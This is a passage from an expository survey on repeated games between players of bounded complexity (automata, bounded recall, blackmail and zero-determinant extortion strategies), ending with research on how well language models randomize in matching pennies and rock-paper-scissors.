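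If the larger machine's size is also subexponential in both T and the smaller machine's size, Theorem 6 of the 1997 chapter applies. The equilibrium payoffs of the match then converge to those of an infinitely repeated game between players of unlimited complexity, so the known last round no longer affects payoffs in the limit.

Theorem 7 shows that limits on the machines' size have no effect once both machines are exponentially large in T, with a large enough constant in the exponent. In the prisoner's dilemma, 2ᵀ − 1 states are enough for any strategy, one for each sequence of moves the opponent may have made so far. Both players can then carry out every step of backward induction, so they defect in every round.

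Neither theorem settles the range between these cases. The payoff guaranteed by Papadimitriou and Yannakakis falls to that of mutual defection when the smaller machine has about T/9 bits of memory, but a machine needs about T bits to carry out every possible strategy.

### A game in which the larger player's reach hurts it

Theorem 5 also requires the game to have an outcome that gives each player strictly more than its punishment level. Neyman shows that this condition matters with the following game, in which player 1 chooses the row and player 2 the column:

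| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **Bottom** | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |

Player 1 can guarantee a payoff of 1 in every round by playing Bottom and can never get more. In any equilibrium, player 1 must therefore get exactly 1 in every round, so the players never play Top and Left. They would do best with Top and Right, which still gives player 1 a payoff of 1 and gives player 2 a payoff of 3.

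In the last round in which player 1 plays Top, player 2 can switch to Left and earn 4. Player 1 would then get 0, so it prefers Bottom in that round. An earlier round then becomes the last one with Top, and the same argument applies to it. If player 2 has at least 2ᵀ states, it can make this switch at any point against any strategy, and the only equilibrium payoff is (1, 1).

Player 2 loses as much as 2 points per round because it can exploit player 1. If player 2's machine were smaller, so that Theorem 6 applied, equilibria with payoffs close to (1, 3) would exist. In the prisoner's dilemma, the smaller player earns enough from cooperation to tolerate being exploited at the end. In this game, however, even one exploited round leaves player 1 worse off than if it had played Bottom throughout.

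Neyman and Spencer point out that, for some games, a complete description of the equilibrium payoffs also depends on Neyman's conjecture that a small machine can stay unpredictable in a short enough match. The conjecture doesn't affect the prisoner's dilemma, because a player can punish by defecting, without having to predict anything.

### Errors and the cost of computing

Equilibria based on exhausting the opponent's machine are fragile. Mor and Rosenschein, in *Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma*, object that such a pattern of play "is highly non-robust and will collapse in the presence of noise". In the business-card example, a single wrong move after the opening leads to permanent defection. If each move has a one-in-a-thousand chance of going wrong, two players have less than a 2% chance of getting through 2,020 rounds without an error.

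Tit-for-tat is enough to sustain cooperation when the machines are too small to count the rounds, but it works only a little better when players sometimes defect by accident. After one accidental defection, two tit-for-tat players take turns exploiting each other and average 2 per round until another error changes the pattern.

Mor and Rosenschein propose limiting computation time instead of memory. The match lasts N ticks of a clock, and a player needs at least one tick for every comparison it makes. If a player is still computing when a tick ends, it makes no move, and both players get 0 if the other one has moved. A player that punishes defection permanently needs one comparison per tick, to check whether the opponent cooperated. A player who wants to defect in the last round must also compare a counter with N. The extra comparison takes another tick, and the opponent treats the missing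 move as a defection. With the payoffs used here and N = 100, a player who counts this way gets at most 295 points instead of 300.

This equilibrium doesn't require an elaborate opening, but like the card exchange, it relies on permanent punishment, so one accidental defection ends cooperation for good. It also requires slow players. Mor and Rosenschein assume that a player can compare fewer than log₂ N bits per tick, which for N = 100 means at most six. An ordinary processor compares 64 bits in a single instruction, so the assumption is reasonable only if one tick lasts about as long as one of the player's basic operations. Mor and Rosenschein also have to limit the players' memory or preparation time, because otherwise a player could work out a strategy for every possible N in advance.

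### Clocks, bits and programs

All the theorems on automata treat the number of the current round as something a player must store. If both players can read it from an external clock, defecting in the last round takes no extra states, because a machine can follow a different rule in that round. The argument against cooperation then works for machines of every size. In the last round where either player might cooperate, that player could switch to defection from then on without using more memory. In zero-sum games, by contrast, the random cycle protects the smaller player even against an opponent with a clock.

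In the example with T = 100, the players can still cooperate in equilibrium if one of them has no clock and at most 98 states. The other can play tit-for-tat and use a clock to defect in round 100, and the equilibrium with totals of 301 and 297 still exists.

Even without a clock, a limit of fewer than T states allows very few bits of memory. Counting to 100 takes 100 states but only 7 bits, and counting to a million takes 20 bits. The exhausting opening raises the limit to any amount of memory that is small compared with T bits. But a player with T bits, or 125 kilobytes in a match of a million rounds, can record every move the opponent makes and is effectively unlimited in this game. The theorems therefore apply to long matches in which at least one player can record only a small part of what has happened.

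In 1986, Nimrod Megiddo and Avi Wigderson replaced the automaton with a Turing machine that has a limited number of internal states. A Turing machine also has an unlimited tape to write on, so limiting its states does not limit its memory as it would an automaton's. It can count the rounds on the tape, but to detect the last round, its program must somehow contain the number T. There are only about a million 20-bit programs, so most values of T above a million need a longer program. Round numbers can be exceptions because they have short descriptions. A limit on program length could therefore prevent a player from defecting in the last of 1,483,907 rounds while allowing it in the last of 2,000,000.

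*Perceptron versus automaton in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma* (2010) pairs an automaton with a perceptron, a simple artificial neuron that adds up weighted inputs and compares the total with a threshold. Each can carry out some strategies that the other cannot. If both machines are limited in complexity, cooperation in almost all rounds is again an equilibrium outcome, so the result does not depend on both players having the same kind of machine.

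Neyman also considered automata that can randomize their moves or transitions during play. This makes the theory trivial for zero-sum games, but Neyman expected the cooperative equilibrium to survive in matches of known length.

A limit on a player's machine does not measure how hard it is to choose one. Papadimitriou and Yannakakis studied that difficulty separately, for games described by a short program that computes the payoffs from the players' strategies, and Tillett and the slides list their results. Deciding whether some reply to a known strategy earns at least a given amount belongs to the class NP, whose problems have solutions that are easy to check but may be hard to find. Deciding whether an equilibrium gives both players at least certain amounts belongs to NEXP, where even checking a proposed solution can take exponential time. These results concern games in general, and a cooperative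 equilibrium can be easy to describe in a particular game, as with the business cards. Two players would still have to settle on the same card length and schedule of checks before the match began.

### When each state has a cost

So far, players have faced a limit on machine size but have had no preference for smaller machines within that limit. If they also prefer smaller machines, cooperation becomes harder to sustain, even in a game that never ends. When two permanent-punishment machines meet, neither ever enters the state in which it defects. A player who cares at all about size would therefore rather use a one-state machine that always cooperates, since it earns just as much. The opponent then earns more by defecting.

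A machine can avoid this problem by using its punishment state at the start. Suppose both players use the following two-state machine:

| State | Action | Next state if opponent plays C | Next state if opponent plays D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (initial) | D | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | C | 2 | 1 |

Both players defect in round 1 and cooperate in every later round, so they average 3. No reply to this machine averages more than 3, and neither player can switch to a one-state machine without losing points. A machine that always cooperates would never move its opponent out of state 1 and would score 0 every round, while one that always defects would alternate between 1 and 4 and average 2½.

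Rubinstein adds the stricter condition that each player's choice of machine must remain optimal at every stage of the game. From round 2 on, both players cooperate forever, so they no longer need state 1 and each would drop it. Rubinstein proves that under this condition cooperation cannot be the outcome of the infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma.

Abreu and Rubinstein let the players choose only once, as in the example above. This allows more outcomes, but still far fewer than when states are free. Along the path of play, each move by either player must always be paired with one particular move by the other. The players can therefore alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, or take turns exploiting each other, but they cannot combine these patterns. In the prisoner's dilemma, the possible average payoffs shrink from a region to two line segments, one between (1, 1) and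 (3, 3) and the other between (1, 3) and (3, 1).

Hernández and Solan show in *Bounded Computational Capacity Equilibrium* (2014) that Abreu and Rubinstein's result depends on how costs and randomness enter the model. Abreu and Rubinstein's players care about size only when two machines earn the same average payoff. If memory instead has an actual cost and players can choose their automata at random, every feasible payoff that gives each player at least its punishment level is again possible in equilibrium. Randomizing can help because a player who doesn't know which machine the opponent has drawn may have a reason to keep states that would be useless against any single machine.

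The business cards have a similar effect on most of a machine's states. The card a machine receives determines which states it uses, and each card is equally likely. Dropping the states for one card saves about 110 states but reduces the player's expected total by more than 3 points, so the player would keep them even with a deduction of one hundredth of a point per state. The exception is the punishment state, which neither machine enters as long as both follow the plan. Even a tiny deduction per state would lead the players to drop it, and the equilibrium would fail unless they could punish with states they use anyway.

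## When the smaller player has the advantage, and when the larger one can threaten

If a match has no last round, simple machines such as tit-for-tat can sustain cooperation, but there are many other equilibria, which divide the gains very differently. A larger machine can help a player by allowing more severe threats. However, a player who adapts to every opponent may concede most of the gains to a machine with only a few states.

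### How size changes the punishment levels

Two players can sustain an agreed cycle of moves if each machine also contains a punishment, which it starts when the other player departs from the cycle. A player gains nothing by departing as long as the cycle gives it at least its punishment level, the lowest average payoff the opponent can force on it. Finding that level is a zero-sum problem, because the punisher's only aim is to reduce the other player's payoff. The zero-sum theorems therefore show how punishment levels depend on the sizes of the machines.

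If neither machine is exponentially larger than the other, both players can stay unpredictable. Ben-Porath showed that the equilibrium payoffs then converge to the same set as for unlimited players. Neyman and Spencer give the folk theorem for a larger machine that is big enough to predict the smaller one almost perfectly. This prediction lowers the smaller player's individually rational level to its pure maxmin and raises the larger player's to what it can earn when it sees every punishing move in advance.

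The effect appears in the battle of the sexes, a game in which two players each choose between the park and the museum. Both want to be in the same place, but player 1, who chooses the row, prefers the park, and player 2 prefers the museum.

| | Park | Museum |
|---|---|---|
| **Park** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Museum** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

With machines of similar size, player 2 can hold player 1 to an average payoff of ⅔ by going to the park at random one time in three. Player 1 can do the same to player 2 by going to the museum at random one time in three. If player 2's machine is exponentially larger, player 2 can predict where player 1 will go and always go elsewhere, which holds player 1 to 0. Player 2 can also choose to go to the same place every time, so player 1 can no longer hold player 2 below 1.

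| | Player 1's possible equilibrium averages | Player 2's possible equilibrium averages |
|---|---|---|
| Machines of similar size | ⅔ to 2 | ⅔ to 2 |
| Player 2's machine exponentially larger | ½ to 2 | 1 to 2 |

Player 1's minimum in the second row is ½, not 0, because every feasible outcome that gives player 2 at least 1 gives player 1 at least ½. The larger machine makes worse outcomes possible for player 1 but does not select them. Meeting at the park every time, player 1's favourite outcome, is still an equilibrium. A larger machine can also shrink the set of equilibrium payoffs. In this game the set shrinks by more than a quarter, because player 2's higher level rules out more outcomes than player 1's lower level lets in.

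Carrying out the threat also hurts player 2, which gets 0 as well while it avoids player 1, although it could get at least 1 by turning up. The definition of equilibrium used here doesn't require player 2 to be willing to carry out the punishment.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a size advantage doesn't change the punishment levels. The harshest punishment is constant defection, which requires no prediction, so the pure maxmin and the value of the punishment game are both 1. Either player can still get as much as 3⅔ in equilibrium, whatever the sizes. If one player gets more than the other in this game, it must be for some reason other than harsher threats.

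### Blackmail by a simple machine

One such reason is commitment. Gilboa and Samet (1989), in *Bounded Versus Unbounded Rationality*, consider a player restricted to connected automata, which can get from any state to any other, against an opponent with no limits. The unlimited player has a dominant strategy, one that does at least as well as any other against every machine it might face. The strategy is to learn which machine it faces and then play the best reply.

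One way to do this is to explore in short bursts, work out which machine fits everything seen so far, and play the best reply to that machine between bursts. The bursts don't affect the long-run average payoff if they become rare enough, and a mistake during one does no lasting damage because the opponent's machine is connected.

If the limited player knows that its opponent will learn its machine and then play the best reply to it, the limited player can choose the machine for which that reply suits the limited player most. Gilboa and Samet call this blackmail, and they subtitle their paper "The Tyranny of the Weak".

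A machine with 29 states can do this in the prisoner's dilemma. It repeats the cycle C, C, D, D, D as long as the other player cooperates in every round. If the other player defects, the machine defects for 24 rounds, whatever the other player does, and then restarts the cycle. The cycle takes five states and the punishment takes 24.

An opponent who complies earns 3, 3, 0, 0, 0 over the cycle, an average of 1.2. The machine earns 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, an average of 3.6. The opponent can instead defect at some point in the cycle and keep defecting throughout the punishment, when it earns 1 per round. The table gives the averages for an opponent who repeats the same plan after each punishment.

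| Opponent's plan | Points | Rounds | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 6 | 5 | 1.20 |
| Defect in round 1 of the cycle | 28 | 25 | 1.12 |
| Defect in round 2 | 31 | 26 | 1.19 |
| Defect in round 3 | 31 | 27 | 1.15 |
| Defect in round 4 | 31 | 28 | 1.11 |
| Defect in round 5 | 31 | 29 | 1.07 |

An opponent that complied for several cycles before defecting would average between 1.2 and one of the lower figures, so always complying is narrowly the best reply. With 23 rounds of punishment, defecting in round 2 would also average exactly 1.2, so 24 is the smallest number of rounds that makes complying strictly better.

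The larger player has made no mistake, since no strategy of any complexity averages more than 1.2 against this machine. The larger player loses out because the smaller one could count on it to adapt.

In zero-sum games, adapting carries no such risk, because whatever is best for the larger player is worst for the smaller one. Gilboa and Samet show that the unlimited player can drive the automaton down to its pure maxmin, even if the automaton isn't connected. The unlimited player can do this from any of the automaton's states, so no early mistake can prevent it.

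### What the blackmail depends on

The punishment has to end because an opponent who is still learning would sooner or later trigger it, and if it were permanent, both players would then average about 1. A machine with the same cycle and permanent punishment would need only six states, and it would make defection even less attractive to an opponent who knew about the punishment. The 29-state machine always returns to the same cycle after punishing, so an opponent can experiment without leaving both players stuck at the low payoff.

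The smaller player must also be right that its opponent will adapt. Against a player who always defects, the 29-state machine earns 0 once and then 1 for 24 rounds, an average of 0.96, which is less than the 1 it would have averaged by always defecting too. The player who always defects averages 1.12, so it loses only 0.08 per round by not adapting.

The larger player could gain from a threat if it could commit to it first. If the smaller player knew in advance that its opponent would accept equal cooperation but answer any other terms with constant defection, it would do best to choose a machine such as tit-for-tat, and both would average 3. The larger player would gain 1.8 points per round by being willing to give up 0.08. But this policy isn't dominant, because against any machine that has already made a harsh demand, the larger player does better by adapting.

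If both players commit to the 29-state machine, they cooperate in rounds 1 and 2, both defect in round 3, and then punish each other for 24 rounds. Each averages 1.15, barely more than they would get from mutual defection.

A player with a billion states could use the same machine as the blackmailer, so the blackmailer's power doesn't come from its small size. A tight limit on size can help only by making it believable that the player won't adapt. *Rule Rationality* (Heller and Winter, 2013) studies a related advantage, which comes from following a rule of thumb across several different games when the opponent may observe this. A player who can reconsider in every game lacks that advantage.

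### Extortion with one round of memory

The same division of the gains doesn't require a punishment phase. In *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, Press and Dyson (2012) discovered strategies that depend only on the previous round and randomize in every round, yet still enforce a fixed linear relation between the two players' average payoffs. They called them zero-determinant strategies, after the algebraic step that makes them work.

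With the payoffs used here, the algebra is unnecessary. Cooperating always costs a player 1 point and gives the other player 3, on top of the 1 point that each gets from mutual defection. Suppose a player cooperates with probability 0.4 after the opponent has cooperated, and never after a defection. If the opponent cooperates in a fraction y of all rounds, this player cooperates in a fraction 0.4y. The averages are

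opponent: 1 − y + 3(0.4y) = 1 + 0.2y

extortionist: 1 − 0.4y + 3y = 1 + 2.6y.

The extortionist's gain over mutual defection is always 13 times the opponent's. The order of the opponent's moves makes no difference, so no amount of memory lets the opponent change this ratio. The opponent does best by cooperating in every round, which gives the extortionist 3.6 and the opponent 1.2, as with the 29-state machine.

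A deterministic automaton can do the same with seven states. It counts the opponent's cooperative moves in groups of five and reciprocates two in each group by cooperating in the next round. Five states keep the count, and two more determine when to reciprocate. This threat is less demanding than 24 rounds of punishment, and the machine's average doesn't fall below 1 against a player who always defects. The machine must reciprocate more than one third of the opponent's cooperative moves, because otherwise the opponent would gain nothing from cooperating. As this share approaches one third, the extortionist's average against full cooperation approaches 3⅔.

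A related strategy fixes the opponent's average payoff. A player who cooperates with probability ⅔ after the opponent cooperates and ⅓ after the opponent defects gives the opponent an average of exactly 2, whatever the opponent does. Press and Dyson show that a player can use such strategies to set the opponent's average anywhere between the payoffs for mutual defection and mutual cooperation, but can't set its own.

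In Press and Dyson's simulations, the payoffs for defecting against a cooperator, mutual cooperation, mutual defection and cooperating against a defector were 5, 3, 1 and 0. One player, the extortionist, used a fixed strategy that made its gain over mutual defection five times the opponent's, while the opponent kept making small changes that raised its own score. In all ten runs shown, the opponent ended up cooperating fully, and the average scores were 3.94 for the extortionist and 1.59 for the opponent. Press and Dyson add that an opponent who suspects the extortionist might change strategy faces an ultimatum game. It can refuse to cooperate in the hope of better terms, which lowers both scores, but refusing achieves nothing if the extortionist can't or won't change.

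Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, paired human subjects with computer opponents and found that extortion can earn more than a generous strategy of the same family. Other extortionists are harder to exploit. Two players who both repay 40% of cooperative moves soon stop cooperating altogether and average a payoff of 1, which is one reason extortion may not last in a population. *Evolutionary instability of zero-determinant strategies demonstrates that winning is not everything* shows that extortionate strategies evolve into less coercive ones unless they can recognize each other.

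### When longer memory is no help

Press and Dyson also claim, more generally, that the player with the shortest memory "in effect sets the rules of the game". Suppose player X uses a fixed strategy that depends only on the last round, and player Y remembers much more. For each of the four possible outcomes of a round, we can calculate how often Y cooperates in the next round, averaged over everything else Y remembers. A player who remembered only one round and cooperated with those frequencies would produce each outcome just as often, and so the same average payoffs. For example, if Y cooperates after every second instance of mutual cooperation, it could just as well toss a coin after each one.

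This argument requires X's next move to depend only on the last round and fresh randomness, so it doesn't contradict the theorems in which a larger machine beats a smaller one. The condition fails if X draws a rule once before the match, because older rounds can reveal which rule X drew. For example, suppose player 1 in matching pennies draws one of two rules, copying the opponent's last move or playing the opposite. An opponent who remembers two rounds can tell which rule player 1 drew and win every round from then on. No opponent who remembers only one round can do that against both rules.

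The short-memory replacement for Y's strategy also depends on X's strategy, so finding it requires knowing X's strategy. A player who uses one strategy against several different opponents can't tailor it to each of them. Glynatsi and Knight (2020), in *Using a theory of mind to find best responses to memory-one strategies*, found that when several players interact, strategies with longer memory can outperform strategies that look back only one round. *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* describes a supercomputer search of deterministic strategies that remember three rounds. One strategy found in that search, CAPRI, came to dominate simulated populations under many conditions.

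Longer memory does not help, however, with the narrower task of enforcing a relation between payoffs. In *Expectation-enforcing strategies for repeated games*, Dimou and McAvoy (2025) prove that if a player has a strategy, however complex, that enforces a payoff relation on average against every opponent, the player can enforce the same relation by mixing between two fixed actions, either of which may be random. One action pushes the payoff total above its target whatever the opponent does, and the other pushes it below. After each round, the player adjusts the probability of choosing each action based on the opponent's last move and the probability it just used.

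Such a strategy is simple to describe but may need many states. The probability it carries from round to round can take many values, perhaps infinitely many, and an automaton would need a different state for each. But if the relation is additive, meaning that each player's move contributes a fixed amount to it regardless of the other's move, the player needs to look only at the opponent's last move. The payoffs used here make the 13-to-1 relation additive, so the extortionist above can ignore everything else.

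Dimou and McAvoy also give a formula for the minimum probability that the match continues after each round. For the 13-to-1 demand, this minimum is 40%, so the match lasts fewer than two rounds on average. At that minimum, the extortionist defects in round 1 and then copies the opponent's last move. The opponent loses 1 point by cooperating but has a 40% chance of getting 3 points back, an average gain of 0.2 points. In shorter matches, the extortionist can't give back enough to make cooperation worthwhile.

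### Why equilibrium strategies can have equal complexity

Kalai and Stanford's result appears to rule out any complexity advantage. They study subgame-perfect equilibria, in which each player's strategy remains optimal after every history, including those that equilibrium play never reaches. For almost all payoffs, no player's strategy in such an equilibrium is more complex than the product of the opponents' complexities. With only one opponent, that product is the opponent's complexity, so the two players' strategies must be equally complex.

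A counting argument suggests why. Against a known machine with n states, a player's future payoffs depend on the past only through the machine's current state. If each state has only one best continuation, the player has at most n different continuation strategies. With several opponents, the player must allow for every combination of their states, so the bound is the product of their numbers of states.

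We can check this with the 29-state blackmailer. An opponent that complies needs only one state. If it must also respond optimally after defecting by accident, it needs one state for cooperating and 24 for defecting during the punishment, or 25 in all. This is within the limit of 29, but the two complexities are unequal, and the pair is indeed not an equilibrium. The 25-state strategy doesn't depend on the blackmailer's moves, so the blackmailer would gain by defecting in every round. In Gilboa and Samet's setting, the smaller player doesn't defect in every round because its opponent would notice and adapt, which requires a far more complex strategy.

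The equal-complexity result also concerns the strategies players use, not the limits they face. A player allowed a million states may have no use for more than 29.

The zero-sum theorems don't contradict this, because they rely on players choosing their machines at random, which Kalai and Stanford rule out. Without random choice, zero-sum games typically have no equilibrium in which to compare complexities, as Ben-Porath pointed out. In matching pennies, for example, whichever player was losing would switch to another machine. The two results agree when the opponent's machine is known, since n states are then enough to beat an n-state machine.

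### Two players against a third

With three players, differences in size can matter even when none of them is exponential, because two players may be able to coordinate their moves against the third. Neyman gives an example in which player 1 chooses Top or Bottom, player 2 chooses Left or Right, and player 3 chooses West or East. Player 3's payoffs are these:

| | Top, Left | Top, Right | Bottom, Left | Bottom, Right |
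|---|---|---|---|---|
| **West** | 0 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| **East** | 8 | 8 | 4 | 0 |

If players 1 and 2 toss separate coins, all four combinations are equally likely and player 3 averages 5 with either move. If they could share one coin and play (Top, Left) on heads and (Bottom, Right) on tails, player 3 would average only 4.

The difference affects what the three players can agree on. Top, Right, West gives payoffs of 8, 0 and 4 to players 1, 2 and 3, and Bottom, Left, East gives 0, 8 and 4. If the players alternated between these outcomes, each would average 4. Players 1 and 2 would accept this, since their punishment levels are 0. Player 3 would accept it only if the others could hold player 3 to 4 instead of 5.

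Players with unlimited memory and no shared coin can't do this, because player 3 sees all their past moves and, given that history, their next moves are independent. But if player 3 has the smallest machine, the others can agree in advance on a fixed sequence that switches irregularly between (Top, Left) and (Bottom, Right). If player 3 has 100 states, the sequence of 199,000 moves that protects a player in matching pennies limits player 3 to an average payoff of 4.4, even if player 3 knows the sequence. Players 1 and 2 each need 199,000 states, or 18 bits of memory compared with player 3's 7.

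Neyman also has a method for when player 1's machine is smaller than player 3's. Player 1 repeats a random cycle, and player 2, whose machine is much larger, records the cycle the first time through and then matches it. With the 10,000-toss cycle from matching pennies, a player 3 with a million states earns at most about 4.2 on average. Player 2 needs about 10,000 bits to record the cycle. Neyman concludes that payoffs of 4 for everyone are possible in the limit if the larger of players 1 and 2 has a memory, measured in bits, that grows much faster than player 3's, provided no machine is exponentially larger than another.

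Memory protects player 3 only if it is much larger than the punishers' memory. Bavly and Peretz (2019), in *Limits of correlation in repeated games with bounded memory*, study this question mainly for players who recall a fixed number of recent rounds. If the two punishers recall at most k rounds and player 3 recalls m, the correlation between the punishers' moves, in bits per round, is at most a constant times k/m. The punishers draw their strategies independently, so only the rounds they both remember can link their later moves. Those k rounds contain a limited number of bits, which the punishers must spread over the m rounds that player 3 can recall.

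When m grows faster than any fixed multiple of k, player 3's level in the limit is therefore at least what it would be if the others tossed separate coins. Recalling a fixed multiple of k isn't always enough, as Peretz had shown. For any multiple, there is a game in which the punishers can hold player 3 close to the level they could reach with a shared coin. In these games, player 1 has many copies of the same action, all with identical payoffs, and can pass information to player 2 by choosing among them.

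The guarantee is also weak at ordinary sizes. Bavly and Peretz's simpler formula, for payoffs that range over one point, bounds player 3's loss from coordination at 2√(ln|A| · k/m), where |A| is the number of combinations of moves in a round. If each player has two moves, |A| is eight, and player 3 would have to recall more than 3,300 times as many rounds as the punishers for this bound to guarantee a loss of no more than 0.05.

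Their example is a three-player version of matching pennies. Player 3 loses 1 point if it plays West against Top, Left or East against Bottom, Right, and otherwise gets 0. In the limit of long recall, its punishment level depends on its relative memory as follows:

| Player 3's recall compared with that of both opponents | Player 3's punishment level |
|---|---|
| Exponentially shorter | −1 |
| Similar | between −½ and −¼ |
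| Much longer, but not exponentially | −¼ |
| Exponentially longer | 0 |

Bavly and Peretz extend their bound to finite automata, but much less is known about the exact levels for three automata of limited size. Gossner and colleagues consider two m-state automata, chosen jointly before the match, against a third player with no limits. The two automata can hold the third player to the shared-coin level, which is −½ in this game, for on the order of m log m rounds. In much longer matches, the third player can learn to predict both machines and raise its average payoff to nearly 0.

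## Whether language models can hide their own patterns and find an opponent's

A larger machine beats a smaller one by finding the pattern in its moves, and the smaller one protects itself by hiding that pattern. Researchers have tested language models on both tasks, mostly in matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors. Comparing the results with the theorems requires a way to measure a language model's size.

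### What plays the part of size

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a short word or a fragment of a longer one. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token from the text in its context window, which has a maximum length. Suppose that the model's weights, the numbers set by its training, stay fixed during the match and that it always outputs the most likely token. If the window contains only the instructions and a record of the latest rounds, the next move depends only on those. The model is then a player with bounded recall, limited to the number of rounds that fit in the window.

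*Computability of Agentic Systems* (2026) proves that a language model with a finite context window is equivalent to a finite state machine. Each possible content of the window counts as one state. Conversely, a model with a window of two tokens can imitate a finite state machine if it has a token for every state. The window holds the current state and the latest input, and the model writes the next state.

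A model's weights, also called parameters, determine how it turns a record of play into a move. They therefore correspond to an automaton's action and transition functions, which the theorems don't count, rather than to its states. A model with ten times as many parameters as another but the same window has no more states. It may use its states much better, but the theorems assume that every player already uses them perfectly.

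By Lehrer's theorem, longer recall gives a player almost no advantage if its logarithm is small compared with the opponent's recall. For two agents whose windows hold 100,000 and 1,000,000 rounds, the ratio is ln(1,000,000)/100,000, or about 0.00014, so the larger window should help very little if the agent with the smaller one randomizes well. This is an inference from a limit theorem about ideal players, and none of the experiments below tests it.

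Suppose the smaller agent plays matching pennies by repeating a cycle of a billion random coin tosses. It can recall 100,000 rounds, which is easily enough to keep its place in the cycle. The larger agent's window holds at most two million bits about past rounds, so its expected accuracy in predicting the next toss is at most about 52.6%. The smaller agent would have to store the whole cycle in its weights, which takes 125 megabytes.

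However, the opponent must not know the cycle. If a language model is deterministic and its prompt is known, anyone with access to the same model can find its next move by running a copy on the same record, just as an attacker can copy a known automaton. A mixed choice therefore requires a random draw before the match, for example of a string that is added to the prompt and kept hidden from the opponent.

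Developers often have models sample each token according to its probability. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (2024) describes a language model as a finite-state Markov chain, a machine that moves between states with fixed probabilities. Sampling provides fresh randomness in every round, as does a tool that returns random numbers. A player that uses either well can protect itself without memory.

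Other tools extend the agent's memory and computation. If the agent can save notes outside its context window and reread them, the window no longer limits what it can remember. An agent that can run code can leave the analysis, such as taking the majority vote among possible machines, to a program. The analysis is then limited by the computer running the program.

The matches in the experiments below last at most 300 rounds, which fit easily into the context windows of recent models. A model that loses such a match therefore doesn't lose because it has too few states, although it may still use the record of past rounds poorly.

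### How predictable the models' own moves are

In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) measured how well language models hide their own patterns, separately from how well they find an opponent's. They tested five versions of Llama 3.1, a Meta model with public weights. The base version was trained only to continue text, and the four aligned versions were trained further to follow instructions and give preferred answers. Each version played 500 ten-round games of rock-paper-scissors. Before each round, the opponent read the model's probabilities for the three moves and played whatever beat the most likely one. Because the opponent didn't have to learn the model's patterns from its past moves, the model's score depended only on how evenly it randomized.

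The table shows wins minus losses as a percentage of rounds:

| Version of Llama 3.1 | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | −21.6 | −15.0 |
| Trained on example answers (Tulu-SFT) | −25.4 | −21.3 |
| Trained on preferences between answers (Tulu-DPO) | −34.9 | −34.0 |
| Full Tulu training | −40.1 | −33.6 |
| Meta's own aligned version | −36.9 | −50.1 |

The base models typically gave their most likely move a probability of about one half, while Meta's larger aligned version was almost completely predictable in some rounds. The aligned versions were also more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss. A one-state machine that randomizes evenly would have scored 0, so the losses come from poor randomizing, which the further training made worse. More parameters helped four of the five versions and hurt Meta's.

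Newer models have the same weakness. *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) tested GPT-6 Luna from OpenAI, Claude Haiku 5.5 from Anthropic, Gemini 3.8 Flash from Google and three models with public weights. Each decision was a single round in a fresh conversation, and the models could reason in writing before choosing. In a version with the same incentives as ordinary matching pennies, the models chose each action about half the time overall, but only because Foster listed each action first in half of the prompts. When they played the side that wins by matching, GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash each chose the first-listed action in 348 to 355 of 360 replies. An opponent who knew the listing order could have won at least about 97% of the time.

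Foster also raised the matching player's prize for matching on one of the two actions. The game is then no longer zero-sum, but in equilibrium the matching player still chooses each action half the time, because its probabilities only have to keep the opponent indifferent. When the prize was eight times the base amount, each of the six models chose the action with the larger prize in at least 95% of replies, and 96% of people chose it in an earlier experiment.

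The models often worked out what the equilibrium required. Foster read a random sample of replies from the versions with a raised prize. All 16 from Gemma 4 and all 12 from Qwen3.8, two of the models with public weights, calculated the equilibrium probabilities correctly but then argued for one particular action, using a probability as a reason to pick the option that looked best.

Giving the models extra memory, in the form of a record of their own past choices, replaced one pattern with another. In a task without an opponent, Foster gave them this record and told them to choose between two letters with equal probability, ten times in a row. Five of the six models came close to equal shares, but by switching letters in 80 to 99% of consecutive choices, whereas a fair coin switches half the time. All 48 of Gemma 4's sequences contained exactly five of each letter, when chance would produce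 about 12 such sequences. In matching pennies, an opponent could exploit such a player by expecting a switch every time, and would be right 80 to 99% of the time.

### Random numbers from a tool or from the model itself

With a random-number tool, language models can make choices at close to the probabilities they are given. In Foster's task with stated probabilities, the tool reduced the average error from 15–19 percentage points to 1–3, about what random sampling alone would produce.

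In the game, however, the models could decide whether to use the tool, and several often didn't. Claude Haiku 5.5 used it for nearly every decision. When the prize was four or eight times the base amount, GPT-6 Luna used it for 85% of decisions, Qwen3.8 for 62% and Gemma 4 for 7%. Foster estimated how much an opponent could gain by studying half of a model's replies and using what it learned to play as well as possible against the other half. The opponent made no detectable gain against Claude Haiku 5.5 or GPT-6 Luna. Against the other four models, it earned about 4 to 14% more than in equilibrium. One of them, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, used the tool for 94% of decisions but still chose the wrong probabilities in one of its two roles.

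*Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* (2025) likewise separates deciding to randomize from producing random moves. Prompting could guide stronger models towards the right randomization, while weaker ones tended to stay deterministic whatever the prompt. Without such prompting, however, stronger models may randomize less. A review of earlier studies in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) concludes that more capable models play more deterministically.

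A model can also produce usable randomness without a tool. In *String Seed of Thought*, Misaki and Akiba (2025) instruct the model to write a random string and then calculate its choice from it. Many models do this by adding up the characters' numerical codes and taking the remainder after division by the number of options. The remainder can be nearly uniform even if the characters are not. Suppose a model chooses heads when the sum is even and tails when it is odd, and each character independently has a 70% chance of having an even code. With ten characters, the probability of heads is ½ + ½ · 0.4¹⁰, or about 50.005%.

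Misaki and Akiba tested the method in 100-round matches of rock-paper-scissors against ten strong bots from a programming competition. The bots could see all of both players' earlier moves, but the model could see none of them. When the model chose freely, it lost consistently. When it was told to choose at random, it did better but still had biases that the bots could exploit. With the random string, its average score was close to zero. This agrees with the theory, which predicts that a player with fresh randomness can break even without any memory of the match.

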